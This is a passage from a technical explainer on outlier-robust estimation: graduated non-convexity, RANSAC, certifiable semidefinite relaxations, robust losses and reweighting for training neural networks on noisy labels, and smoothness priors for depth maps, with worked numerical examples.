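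The duality splits the problem into two easy ones. With the weights fixed, finding the pose is a weighted least-squares problem, and with the pose fixed, each weight has a formula. Alternating between the two never increases the joint objective. But the joint problem is still nonconvex, so the alternation can get stuck even when it solves both parts exactly, as the five readings show.

### Removing the convexity in steps

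Graduated non-convexity (GNC) starts with a convex version of the loss and gradually turns it into the robust one, using each solution as the starting point for the next. For the truncated squared loss, Yang and colleagues use a control parameter μ and these weights:

- w = 1 if r² ≤ c²μ/(μ + 1)
- w = 0 if r² ≥ c²(μ + 1)/μ
- w = (c/r)·√(μ(μ + 1)) − μ in between

As μ grows, the range in between shrinks until only the hard cutoff at c remains. The method begins with an ordinary least-squares fit, whose largest residual is r_max, and sets μ = c²/(2r_max² − c²). This puts the cutoff for zero weight at √2 times the largest residual, so every measurement starts with some weight. The method multiplies μ by 1.4 after each round.

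For the five readings, r_max is 14.4 and μ starts at 1/413.72, or 0.0024.

| Round | μ | Residual at which the weight reaches 0 | Weight of a 2.0 reading | Weight of the 20.0 reading | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0024 | 20.4 | 0.0113 | 0.0010 | 2.39 |
| 2 | 0.0034 | 17.2 | 0.145 | 0 | 2.013 |
| 3 | 0.0047 | 14.6 | 1 | 0 | 2.006 |

All the weights in the first round are tiny, but only their ratios affect the estimate. A good reading has about eleven times the weight of the bad one, which moves the estimate from 5.6 to 2.39. The bad reading then has a residual of 17.6, just beyond the new cutoff, so it no longer affects the estimate. Three more rounds give estimates of 2.003, 2.001 and 2.000.

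GNC needs no initial guess from the user, but it depends on the least-squares fit it starts from, so it can also go wrong. In the line example from the previous section, with ten points at (1, 2) and an outlier at (100, 0), least squares starts at a slope of 0.002, where the outlier has a residual of 0.2 and each good point has a residual of 2.0. With c = 1, the first reweighting gives the outlier a weight of 1 and each good point a weight of 0.06. By the fourth reweighting, all ten good points have a weight of zero and the slope is exactly 0, the wrong local minimum of the truncated loss.

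Yang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee global optimality, and their evidence is experimental. They added a global solver for the weighted least-squares step to older versions of GNC, which extends the method to problems where that step has no closed-form solution. They tested it by registering a scanned model of a rabbit using 100 matches, with some of the measured points replaced by random ones. GNC worked with up to 80% outliers and failed at 90%. In pose graph optimisation, which reconstructs a robot's path from measurements of relative motion, it performed acceptably with up to 70–80% outliers on one dataset and 90% on another.

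They compared GNC with RANSAC, the usual method for consensus maximisation. RANSAC draws a few matches at random, computes a pose from them, counts how many other matches agree and keeps the pose with the largest count. For point clouds, each draw needs three matches. If half the matches are wrong, about one draw in eight contains only inliers, and 35 draws give a 99% chance of at least one such draw. The same chance takes 574 draws at 80% outliers and about 4,600 at 90%. In the rabbit test at 80% outliers, RANSAC took 218 milliseconds, while the two versions of GNC took 22 and 23.

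RANSAC also failed at 90% outliers, but Yang and colleagues had capped it at 1,000 draws, so this result does not show how it would perform with more. Their test on meshes shows a more basic weakness. The solver there needed 12 matches per draw, so at 50% outliers, RANSAC needs about 18,900 draws for a 99% chance of getting at least one with no outliers. It was limited to 10,000 draws and failed at that outlier rate, while GNC still worked at 80%.

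### Proving that a fit is optimal

GNC and RANSAC both return a pose without indicating whether a better one exists. Any pose gives an upper bound on the lowest possible cost, so showing that a pose is optimal also requires a lower bound. At 2.0 metres, the truncated cost of the five readings is 1.02. A proof that no depth has a lower cost would show that this estimate is a global minimum.

A convex relaxation can supply such a bound. Yang and Carlone (2020), in *One Ring to Rule Them All*, first rewrite truncated least squares with polynomials. They give each match a variable θ, which is +1 for an inlier and −1 for an outlier, and replace min(r², c²) with

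(1 + θ)/2 · r² + (1 − θ)/2 · c²

The condition θ² = 1 restricts θ to +1 or −1, and polynomial equations also describe the set of rotations. The reformulation is exact so far, and the problem is as hard as before.

The relaxation is easier to see in a smaller problem. Let θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ each be +1 or −1, and minimise S = θ₁θ₂ + θ₂θ₃ + θ₁θ₃. At least two of the signs must agree, so the minimum is −1. The relaxation replaces each product with a free number and arranges them in a 3×3 matrix M with ones on the diagonal. It requires M to be positive semidefinite, which means vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Matrices with this property form a convex set. Minimising a linear function over such matrices, subject to linear constraints, is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time.

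The optimum of this program is −1.5, with every product equal to −0.5. No choice of signs produces those products, so the bound is valid but too low. Since (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)² equals 3 + 2S and a square is never negative, S is at least −1.5, which confirms the bound.

A larger relaxation also allows squares of expressions that contain products. For signs, (1 + S)² equals 4(1 + S), so 1 + S cannot be negative because it is a quarter of a square. This gives the exact bound S ≥ −1. Repeating this enlargement produces the Lasserre hierarchy, a sequence of semidefinite programs whose bounds never get worse. For the polynomial problems of Yang and Carlone, the bound reaches the true minimum after finitely many steps, though the program may be enormous by then.

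For a robust pose problem, let p be the lower bound from the relaxation and f the cost of the best pose found. The true minimum lies between them, and the relative gap is (f − p)/f. A gap of zero, up to numerical precision, certifies the pose as a global minimum. If the matrix in the relaxation has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, it corresponds to an actual pose and choice of inliers, and that pose is the unique global minimum.

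A positive gap does not show whether a solution is optimal. The signs (1, 1, −1) are optimal in the small example, but the first relaxation leaves a gap of 0.5 and so cannot confirm that they are. If the relaxation for the five readings had returned 0.90, the gap at 2.0 metres would be 12%, but the depth would still be correct.

### Problem sizes and run times

Certifying a solution can require solving a large semidefinite program. Zhao and colleagues describe a polynomial problem with ten unknowns whose fourth-order relaxation has 43,758 linear constraints and a matrix with 1,001 rows. Low orders often suffice in vision, but nobody can be sure of that in advance. Handling outliers adds one unknown per match. For a rotation and 100 matches, even the second-order relaxation, the lowest that applies, has a matrix with 6,105 rows.

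Yang and Carlone noticed that each match's polynomial contains only the pose and that match's own sign, so they could leave many products out of the relaxation. The smaller relaxation was still exact in their tests. In 2020, standard software could solve it for about 20 matches, and a separate method could check a given pose for about 100 matches.

In the follow-up, *Certifiably Optimal Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, Yang and Carlone (2022) report that the relaxation was exact with up to 60–90% outliers, depending on the task. Their solver, STRIDE, alternates between steps on the convex program and fast local searches on the original problem. It handled about 100 matches and was up to 100 times faster than existing solvers, while, in their words, "still being far from real-time". STRIDE can start from a pose found by GNC or RANSAC. It certifies that pose if it is optimal, and otherwise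 can detect that it is suboptimal and move to a better one.

They also define a certifiable algorithm as one that runs in polynomial time and returns a certified global minimum on common inputs. It may fail on the worst inputs, but it must then report how far from optimal the result could be. This definition is consistent with the hardness results, and it lets a robot discard a doubtful pose instead of acting on it.

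Checking that a pose is optimal can take much less computation than finding one. The certificate is a matrix H such that, for every allowed solution x, xᵀHx equals the objective value of x minus that of the candidate. If H is positive semidefinite, no allowed x can have a lower objective value than the candidate. In simple cases, linear equations determine H, so the check is fast. But making a relaxation exact often requires extra constraints, which leave infinitely many possible matrices H. Finding a suitable one used to require solving the whole semidefinite program.

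*Following a Unique Path* (Holmes, Goudar and Barfoot, 2026) addresses this case with a certifier called CP-Cert, which starts from the candidate and searches for a nearby region where the certificate is unique. CP-Cert ran up to a thousand times faster than solving the program directly. For comparison, the paper cites about 12 seconds for an earlier method that certified a robust registration with some 200 matches as a single problem.

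Part of the gain comes from splitting the task. A rigid motion preserves distances, so the distance between the points of any two correct matches must be the same in both clouds. Holmes and colleagues link each pair of matches that passes this test, then look for the most strongly linked group in which every pair is linked. CP-Cert certifies that group, then separately certifies the least-squares pose computed from it. They acknowledge that the two certificates together do not certify a solution to the original robust problem.

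CP-Cert was tested in 900 trials with 100 matches each, half of them wrong, under settings that ranged from far too strict to far too loose. In 842 trials the relaxation had a rank-one solution, so the true optimum was known. CP-Cert never certified a suboptimal group in these trials. The fast local solver reached the optimum in about 83% of them, and CP-Cert certified nearly all of those results. The relaxation had no rank-one solution in the other 58 trials, so it was usually exact in these tests but is not guaranteed to be.

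*PnP* (2026) presents a certifiable solver for estimating a camera's pose from its view of known 3D points, and proves that the solver's relaxation is stable, meaning it remains exact when the noise is small enough. The proof concerns the maximum-likelihood pose and does not cover cases where a large share of the matches are wrong.

### When the best fit is close to the truth

Carlone's estimation contracts give the conditions on the measurements under which an optimal pose is also close to the true one. He assumes an adversary who sees all the data and replaces a fixed fraction of it with arbitrary values.

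When most matches are inliers, choosing the pose that fits the most matches can limit the error an adversary causes. Say a pose fits a match if the residual is at most c, and suppose the true pose fits 60 of 100 matches. The estimated pose then fits at least 60 as well, so the two poses must both fit at least 20 of the same matches. Each shared match lies within c of both poses' predictions, so those predictions differ by at most 2c. If the unknown is a single depth, the estimate is within 2c of the truth, whatever the adversary did with the other 40 matches.

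For a pose, the shared matches must also determine it. If all 20 lie on one straight line, the object can still rotate about that line without changing any of their residuals. The contract must therefore require the inliers to be spread out enough that any 20 of them determine the pose.

Carlone's theorems use more refined versions of this requirement, including anti-concentration and hypercontractivity. Anti-concentration limits how many inliers can be uninformative about the same direction, and hypercontractivity limits how far a few extreme measurements can dominate the rest. The theorems cover all three formulations in the table above when outliers are well below half of the data. They apply to the estimate that a semidefinite relaxation computes, so they are more useful than a statement about an ideal minimum that perhaps no algorithm can find.

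These guarantees mostly need high-order relaxations, which take too much computation to run. In Carlone's experiments on finding a rotation, low-order relaxations already gave very good estimates, better than anyone can currently prove, and he describes the gap between theory and practice as large. The assumptions behind the guarantees often held on real data.

### More outliers than inliers

When more than half of the matches are outliers, the counting argument fails, because two groups of 40 among 100 matches may have no members in common. Fitting can still succeed in experiments with 80% or 90% outliers when the outliers are scattered, but those results do not carry over to clustered outliers, such as the points on a passing vehicle.

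When many detections are wrong, a method can return several answers. Suppose the depth readings are 2.0, 2.1, 19.9, 20.0 and 20.1, and only the first two are right. Any method that looks for the largest group will return 20.0. List-decodable estimation returns a short list, here 2.05 and 20.0, and guarantees that with high probability at least one entry is close to the truth. The list can be short because only a few separate groups can be as large as the group of inliers. If a quarter of the data are inliers, there can be at most four such groups.

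Carlone adapted an existing list-decodable method to geometric problems. The version with proofs again needs relaxations that take a lot of computation, so he also tested a low-order version that takes less. It recovered accurate rotations at high outlier rates, where the three single-answer formulations fail. When several rotations had generated different parts of the data, it recovered all of them. In the vehicle example, it would estimate the vehicle's motion and the robot's at the same time. Choosing between the two estimates takes other information, such as readings from the robot's wheel sensors.

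### Certified and still wrong

Some certified answers in the experiments of Holmes and colleagues are wrong. When they set the tolerance to at least 30 times the actual noise, the global optimum accepted all 100 matches, including the 50 false ones. A certificate for that group is valid because no other group scores higher. It doesn't prove that the matches are correct, although Holmes and colleagues write that their pipeline's correspondences "are certified to be correct". In their tests, the tolerance was useful between half and twice the value that matched the noise.

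They also built a scene with two copies of the same object in different poses, one with 150 matching points and the other with 50. CP-Cert certified the larger copy, which the experiment had defined as the right answer. The certificate would have been just as valid if the larger group had been points on a passing vehicle.

The back end can fail to detect the network's errors at all. Suppose a perturbation of the image makes a network place every wheel and headlight too far to the left, by amounts that correspond to a small sideways movement of the car. The detections still agree with each other, so the back end finds a pose with tiny residuals and a gap of zero, but the pose is wrong by exactly that movement. A robust loss does not help here, just as it does not help when all five depth readings shift equally.

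The certificate takes the detections as given, so it covers only the optimisation that follows. An estimation contract covers more than this, but it assumes, among other things, that enough detections are accurate to within c. If someone may have altered the image, justifying that assumption requires a guarantee about the network itself.

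## Training a network on data that contain outliers

The first section showed that training is nonconvex even for a network with two weights, a and b, that predicts ab for a label of 1. Its squared loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0, the gradient is zero and the matrix of second derivatives has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off it, so its eigenvalues are +1 and −1. The loss rises if a and b move in opposite directions from the origin and falls if they move together. The origin is therefore a saddle point, which a convex function cannot have.

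Choosing another convex loss does not remove the saddle. The absolute loss |ab − 1| equals 1 − ab near the origin, so it has the same second derivatives there. For any smooth loss ρ of the residual r = y − f, the chain rule splits the matrix of second derivatives into two parts:

ρ″(r)·∇f∇fᵀ − ρ′(r)·∇²f

If ρ is convex, the first part never curves downwards. The second part, the influence times the curvature of the prediction, can curve either way. It is zero in a linear model because the prediction has no curvature. In a network, a bounded influence limits this part but does not remove it.

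The saddle does little harm because gradient descent with small steps, started anywhere off the line a = −b, moves away from it and reaches a global minimum, where ab = 1. When the data contain outliers, reaching the global minimum can do more harm than the saddle.

### A network large enough to fit every label

Suppose the five depth readings 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 20.0 are labels for five images, whose single feature z equals 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn. A small network computes max(z − k, 0) for k = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, multiplies the results by 2.0, −1.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 17.9, and adds the products. Its outputs match all five labels exactly. The last unit is zero for the first four images, so its large weight raises the fifth output to the bad reading of 20.0 without affecting the others.

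Every robust loss described so far is zero when the residual is zero, so this network minimises all of them, and the Tukey loss has the same global minimum as the squared loss. The median was robust to the bad reading because a single number cannot match five different readings.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n images of d numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, that is 103,072 weights. One of the networks they trained on such images had about 1.65 million.

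*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) showed that ordinary training can fit a network to random labels. An Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after every label was replaced with a random one. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives, compared with 85.75% when it was trained on the true labels with the same settings. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that random labels would have produced a high training error if these networks could represent only simple rules.

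When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, but test error rose gradually with the share of corrupted labels. The networks therefore retained some of what they had learned from the correct labels, even though they also memorised the wrong ones.

A strong enough penalty on the weights can change the minimum, but the usual penalties often do not prevent memorisation. Even with weight decay, which penalises large weights, Inception fitted random CIFAR-10 labels, though AlexNet did not. Without such a penalty, any protection has to come from where training starts, when it stops, and how much each example counts along the way.

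### Simple patterns come first

Stopping training early can help because networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The networks first learned simple patterns shared by many examples. Some regularisation methods also made the networks slower to memorise noise while still letting them learn from real data.

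*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that this observation lacked a rigorous explanation. More is known about deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together. They learn the strongest correlations between input and output first and the noisy ones late.

The two-weight network shows why. Let its target be s, the strength of a pattern, instead of 1, and start with a = b = 0.01. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the product p = ab grows at the rate 2p(s − p), so it grows faster from the start for a strong pattern. A pattern of strength 1 takes 4.6 units of time to reach half its final value, and a pattern of strength 0.1 takes 34.5. If training stops at time 15, the network has learned nearly all of the strong pattern and only 2% of the weak one.

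Early stopping can also lose correct patterns that occur in few training images, because these contribute little to the correlation. Choosing when to stop usually requires a validation set, a separate set of images for measuring error during training. If its labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, the validation error can keep falling while the network learns those mistakes.

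### Losses for wrong class labels

A classifier assigns a probability to each class. Let p be the probability of the labeled class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p. The mean absolute error is 1 − p, up to a constant factor.

A loss is noise-tolerant if wrong labels do not change which weights minimise its expected value. Ghosh and colleagues showed in 2015 and 2017 that cross-entropy is not noise-tolerant, but that mean absolute error is if the share of wrong labels is below 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes (as recounted by Talak, Georgiou and colleagues in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, 2025). With ten classes, the limit is 90%.

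The proof is short. The K probabilities add up to 1, so the mean absolute errors for all K possible labels add up to K − 1. Suppose a label is correct with probability 1 − λ and otherwise equally likely to be any of the other classes. If ℓ is the loss with the correct label, the expected loss with the noisy label is

(1 − λ)·ℓ + λ/(K − 1)·(K − 1 − ℓ) = (1 − λK/(K − 1))·ℓ + λ

The factor in front of ℓ is positive when λ is below 1 − 1/K, so the noisy loss and the clean loss have the same minimizer. At λ = 1 − 1/K, every class is equally likely to appear as the label, so the labels carry no information.

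The theorem assumes uniform noise, but real labeling mistakes are often more systematic. Suppose annotators label 60% of the huskies in a ten-class dataset as wolves. The share of wrong labels is well below 90%, but the expected mean absolute error on a husky image is smallest when the network assigns probability 1 to "wolf".

It also assumes infinite data and exact minimisation. On a finite training set, a network that can fit every label reduces the mean absolute error to zero by memorising the wrong labels too. Talak and colleagues object that even the squared loss counts as noise-tolerant in regression if the outliers average to zero, although a single outlier can ruin a squared-loss fit to finite data.

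Although cross-entropy is not noise-tolerant, a flexible enough network trained with it on infinite data still ranks the true class first under 40% uniform label noise with ten classes. The loss is minimized when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and each other class 0.044. In practice, the losses differ more in how they affect training on limited data.

The gradient of the mean absolute error is p times the gradient of cross-entropy, where p is the probability the network gives to the example's label. A wrong label with a probability of 0.01 therefore produces a gradient a hundred times smaller than under cross-entropy. But an untrained network with 1,000 classes gives every label a probability of about 0.001, so the gradients from correct labels are also very small, and learning starts slowly. Generalised cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy are compromises between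 the two losses. The table shows the size of an example's gradient relative to its gradient under ordinary cross-entropy.

| Loss | Formula | Pull at p = 0.9 | at p = 0.1 | at p = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | −log p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generalised, q = 0.5 | (1 − p^q)/q | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Symmetric, a = 4 | (−log p + a(1 − p))/(1 + a) | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 − p | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

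Generalised cross-entropy approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals the mean absolute error at q = 1. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a multiple of the mean absolute error to cross-entropy, so the pull of an unlikely label never falls below 1/(1 + a). With either loss, a network learns faster from unlikely labels, including wrong ones, than it does with the mean absolute error. The proof above does not apply to either loss, because the losses for the K possible labels do not add up to a constant.

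### Tukey's and Barron's losses in networks

Regression networks can be trained directly with the robust losses from the second section. In *Robust Optimization for Deep Regression* (2015), Belagiannis, Rupprecht and colleagues trained a network to locate a person's joints in a photograph and compared the Tukey loss with the squared loss. They scaled the residuals by the MAD and used the standard cutoff of 4.685.

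A newly initialised network has large residuals on almost all examples. Since the Tukey loss has no gradient beyond its cutoff, some examples might contribute nothing to training. Belagiannis and colleagues therefore multiplied the median absolute deviation (MAD) by seven for the first 50 iterations, about a quarter of a pass through the data.

The table gives the percentage of body parts that each version located correctly.

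| Dataset | Squared loss | Tukey loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PARSE | 61.1 | 68.5 |
| LSP | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| Football | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| Volleyball | 78.7 | 81.7 |

On PARSE, training with the Tukey loss also reached the squared loss's lowest error 20 times faster. Accuracy did not improve for every body part, and on the volleyball images it fell from 90.4% to 86.4% for upper legs.

Belagiannis and colleagues count both rare body poses and imprecise annotations as outliers, and the scores do not separate the two. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from ignoring bad labels, and the average could rise even if results on unusual poses got worse.

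Barron tested his loss with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and learns to generate new images from such codes. Each output value had its own shape parameter α, which training adjusted along with the weights. The scores below are lower bounds on the log-likelihood of face images that the network had not seen, so higher is better. Depending on the row, the model represents an image as pixels, cosine waves or wavelets, which are localised wave patterns.

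| Representation | Normal | Cauchy | Student's t | Barron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | 8,662 | 9,602 | 10,177 | 10,240 |
| Cosine waves | 31,837 | 31,295 | 32,804 | 32,806 |
| Wavelets | 31,505 | 35,779 | 36,373 | 36,316 |

Student's t-distribution, which is older and also has adjustable tails, did about as well and was slightly better on wavelets. The advantage therefore comes from adapting the tails to each output, which other formulas besides Barron's can do. However, Barron reports that the models with Student's t produced grey backgrounds when they used cosine waves or wavelets.

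Barron replaced the loss of an existing network that estimates depth from a single image and learned from video without depth labels. His average error, which combines seven standard measures, fell by 17%, from 0.398 for the original network when he reran it to 0.332 for the version with adaptive α.

However, much of that reduction came from changes unrelated to robustness. Barron also made the loss compare wavelets instead of pixels and removed some components that no longer helped. With these changes, fixing α at 1, which is close to the original absolute loss, gave an error of 0.356. Fixing α at 2, the squared loss, gave 0.349, and the Cauchy loss gave 0.350. Lowering α from 2 to 0 during training gave 0.341. Learning a separate α for each wavelet coefficient improved on the best fixed value by about 5%. Both experiments show that an adaptive loss can suit heavy-tailed image data, but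 neither added wrong labels, so they do not show how well it resists corruption.

### A weight for each example's ordinary loss

The duality in the previous section turns a robust loss into weighted least squares. Applied directly to a classifier, it would give a weighted sum of squared cross-entropies, which is not a natural training objective. Talak and colleagues adapt it by applying a function σ, the robust kernel, to the ordinary loss fᵢ of each example. Minimising the sum of σ(fᵢ) is then equivalent to minimising

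Σ [uᵢfᵢ + Φ(uᵢ)]

over the network's weights and the example weights uᵢ, which lie between 0 and 1. As before, Φ is the charge for ignoring an example. The result follows from the original duality if fᵢ takes the place of the squared residual.

The equivalence requires the slope of σ to approach 1 for small losses, approach 0 for large losses, and decrease in between. σ then leaves small losses almost unchanged and gives very large ones little influence. The best weight for an example with loss f is the slope σ′(f). The definition of a robust kernel also allows the slope to stay constant over a range, so it includes the truncated kernel.

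| Kernel | σ(f) | Example weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncated | min(f, c) | 1 below c, then 0 |
| Geman-McClure | cf/(c + f) | (c/(c + f))² |
| Mean absolute error | 1 − exp(−f) | exp(−f) |

If f is the cross-entropy, exp(−f) equals p, the same factor by which the mean absolute error reduces the influence of an unlikely label. The adapted duality puts losses from robotics and image classification in the same form, so each field can try the other's losses. Talak and colleagues include symmetric cross-entropy among the valid kernels, but it does not meet their second condition because its slope levels off at 1/(1 + a) instead of falling to zero.

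### The Adaptive Alternation Algorithm

Talak and colleagues use this duality in a training method that they call the Adaptive Alternation Algorithm. The user supplies ζ, the expected fraction of inliers. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary loss of the training examples with the current network.
2. Every few rounds, adjust the kernel's scale c until the average example weight equals ζ.
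3. Set each example's weight to σ′(f).
4. Keep these weights fixed and take T gradient steps on the weighted loss.

The second step treats an example's weight as the probability that it is an inlier. If 80% of the examples are inliers, these probabilities should average 0.8. A binary search finds the c that gives this average. The search replaces the graduated non-convexity schedule, but the user has to choose ζ.

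The truncated kernel trains on the fraction ζ of examples with the lowest losses, which makes the method a form of least trimmed squares that reselects the examples as training proceeds. If five examples have losses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.46, and ζ is 0.8, the kernel keeps the first four and drops the last. For the same examples and ζ, the Geman-McClure kernel needs a scale of about 0.59, which gives the first four examples weights between 0.88 and 0.97 and the last one 0.32. The outlier therefore keeps about a third of its influence even though ζ equals the true fraction of inliers.

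The weights depend on the current losses, so they protect the network only while it fits the outliers badly. If the network memorises a wrong label, that example's loss falls to zero and its weight rises to 1.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition and the convergence theorem

Talak and colleagues also ask whether training approaches the minimum of the outlier-free loss, which is the average loss the network would have if every label were correct. Their theorem uses the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition instead of convexity. A function satisfies it if, at every point,

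loss − lowest possible loss ≤ ‖gradient‖²/(2μ)

for some fixed μ > 0. The gradient can then be zero only at a global minimum. For the two-weight network, the squared length of the gradient is 2(a² + b²) times the loss. The condition therefore holds with μ = 1 wherever a² + b² is at least 1, although the loss is not convex there, and it fails at the saddle.

The theorem for the alternation algorithm assumes that:

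- Each example's loss with its correct label is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the change in the weights.
- Each of these losses satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition.
- The gradient of each of these losses never points against the gradient of their average.
- During training, the network's weights stay in a region where every example weight is above some β > 0 and the outliers' disturbance is bounded.

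The disturbance is the difference between an outlier's actual gradient and the gradient it would have with the correct label. Talak and colleagues assume that the disturbance is at least as large as the correct gradient. The last condition is that the disturbance's squared length times the squared example weight stays below a constant M on average. By the theorem, a small enough step size then brings the expected outlier-free loss within any chosen ε of its minimum.

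Talak and colleagues' theorem for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network from one random example or a small batch at a time, has a similar bound without the example weights. Because these weights are at most 1, the bound on the disturbance is easier to meet with the robust kernel. They conclude that the kernel enlarges the region from which training converges. If the algorithm takes several steps between updates of the example weights, the bound must also hold for weights computed several steps earlier.

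The theorem has no counterpart to a breakdown point. Talak and colleagues write that they found it "hard to obtain an explicit relation between convergence and the fraction of outliers". The fraction appears only in the limit on the step size. A user also cannot check in advance that training will stay in the required region, because the disturbances are unknown.

The theorems' guarantees are also too strong, because the proofs drop a negative term that matters when outliers err in a consistent direction. Suppose four depth readings are 2.0 and the fifth is 20.0, and the network is a single number w with the loss ½(w − y)². The bad reading's disturbance is −18 for every w, and all the conditions for stochastic gradient descent hold between 2 and 20. By the theorem, w should converge to 2.0, but stochastic gradient descent with small steps settles around the mean, 5.6. The alternation algorithm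 with a Geman-McClure kernel and ζ = 0.9 has the same problem. Its five weights add up to 4.5, so the bad reading has a weight of at least 0.5 and the weighted mean is at least 4.0. For stochastic gradient descent, the dropped term vanishes if the disturbances average to zero, but this condition is far more restrictive than allowing arbitrary outliers.

Talak and colleagues also assume the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for each example and infer it for the average, which does not follow in general. The function x² + 3 sin²x and its shift by π both satisfy the condition, but their average has a local maximum halfway between their minima. The theorem also excludes the truncated kernel, because it gives some examples zero weight.

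### Results with up to 90% outliers

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In the first experiment, Talak and colleagues fitted a linear model to 1,000 points and added large, zero-mean errors to between 0% and 90% of the labels. Stochastic gradient descent, using one point at a time, did not converge because single outliers kept pushing it away from the solution. The alternation algorithm was steadier and more accurate. Gradient descent on all points at once also found the correct solution, since the errors largely cancelled out.

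They then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes through the data, replacing up to 90% of the labels at random. All three versions of their algorithm had higher test accuracy than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Uniformly random label errors are the easiest kind for such methods to handle, because similar images seldom get the same wrong label. The experiment did not test errors from annotators who repeatedly confuse the same two classes.

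The last experiment used Nerfacto, a network that learns a three-dimensional scene from photographs and renders it from new viewpoints. Talak and colleagues picked training pixels at random and added noise to the camera rays through them, so the network matched those pixels to the wrong lines of sight. With 80% of the pixels corrupted, the standard optimiser, Adam, produced no recognisable scene. The alternation algorithm with the truncated kernel produced good views at 80% and still worked well at 90%.

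The truncated kernel gave the best results in this experiment, perhaps because it removes outliers completely, while the Geman-McClure kernel still gives them some weight. The corruption was also scattered, and a person who stands in the same place in most of the photographs would be a harder case, like the vehicle in front of the robot's camera.

### Choosing the inlier fraction without losing rare examples

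The most direct way to choose ζ is to check some labels by hand. If 20 out of 200 randomly chosen labels are wrong, the true share is probably between 6% and 15%, so ζ should be between 0.85 and 0.94. It makes sense to train with a few values in this range and compare them on a validation set with carefully checked labels.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the truncated kernel with ζ set to 0.95 leaves at least half of the wrong labels in use. With ζ set to 0.7, it discards correctly labeled examples amounting to at least 20% of the dataset, and these are the ones that are hardest for the network to fit. Early in training, the losses are a poor guide to which labels are wrong, so it is safer to start with ζ near 1 and lower it once the network has learned the common patterns, much as Belagiannis and colleagues began with a wider scale.

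Rare examples are at particular risk of being dropped because a high loss can mean either a wrong label or a pattern the network has not yet learned. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 training images have wrong labels and another 100 are correctly labeled images of people doing handstands. With ζ = 0.94, the truncated kernel drops 600 images, which could be all the wrong labels and all the handstands. The network then gets no gradient from the handstands, their losses stay high, and the method keeps dropping them. If handstands are as rare among the test images, failing on all of them lowers the average accuracy by at most one percentage point, and dropping the wrong labels may raise it by more.

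Comparing discard rates across groups, such as classes, cameras, lighting conditions or poses, can reveal the problem. If the method drops 6% of all images but 80% of the handstands, someone should look at the discarded handstands. It also helps to measure test error for each group and to check a random sample of the discarded images by hand. If most of their labels are correct, ζ is too low or the method is dropping a rare group.

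When too many images have been discarded to inspect them all, another test is to train on half of them, together with the retained data, and measure the error on the other half. If the error is well below that of the original network, the discarded images share a pattern. For example, training on correctly labelled handstands helps the network classify other handstands, which training on random wrong labels would not do. Systematic mistakes, such as huskies labelled as wolves, also pass this test, so a person still has to look at some of the images before returning the group to the training set.

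## Adding a smoothness prior to a depth map, motion field or image

A depth map has one unknown per pixel, so, like a network that memorises wrong labels, it can fit every bad measurement exactly whatever the loss. A smoothness prior adds the assumption that neighbouring values are usually similar. The estimate x then minimises an energy with two terms:

D(x, y) + λR(x)

The data term D penalises differences between x and the measured map y. The smoothness term R penalises differences between neighbouring values of x, and the prior weight λ sets the strength of R relative to D.

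### What each prior assumes about edges

*Determining Optical Flow* (Horn and Schunck, 1981) used a quadratic prior to estimate optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames. This prior adds up the squared differences between neighbouring values, so it favours gradual change. In a depth map, a jump from 2 to 6 metres between two pixels adds 4² = 16 to the sum. Four steps of 1 metre add only 4, so the prior turns sharp edges into ramps.

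Rudin, Fatemi and Osher (1992), in *Nonlinear total variation based noise removal algorithms*, replaced the squares with absolute values. The resulting prior, total variation, gives the jump and the ramp the same penalty of 4, so the data determine which is chosen. It is also convex. Earlier models marked edges explicitly and added a fixed penalty for each, but Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues (2009), in *An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis*, note that those problems are nonconvex and that there is in general no way to tell whether a candidate solution is the minimum.

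A third version keeps total variation and also measures the distance to the data with absolute values. The table shows the exact minimisers for two short signals with λ = 1. The first signal contains an edge and the second contains an outlier. (The squared data term and the quadratic prior both include a factor of ½.)

| Prior | Data term | Result for (0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10) | Result for (0, 0, 10, 0, 0) |
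| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic | Squared | 0.6, 1.1, 2.8, 7.2, 8.9, 9.4 | 0.9, 1.8, 4.5, 1.8, 0.9 |
| Total variation | Squared | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 9.7, 9.7, 9.7 | 0.5, 0.5, 8, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Total variation | Absolute | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

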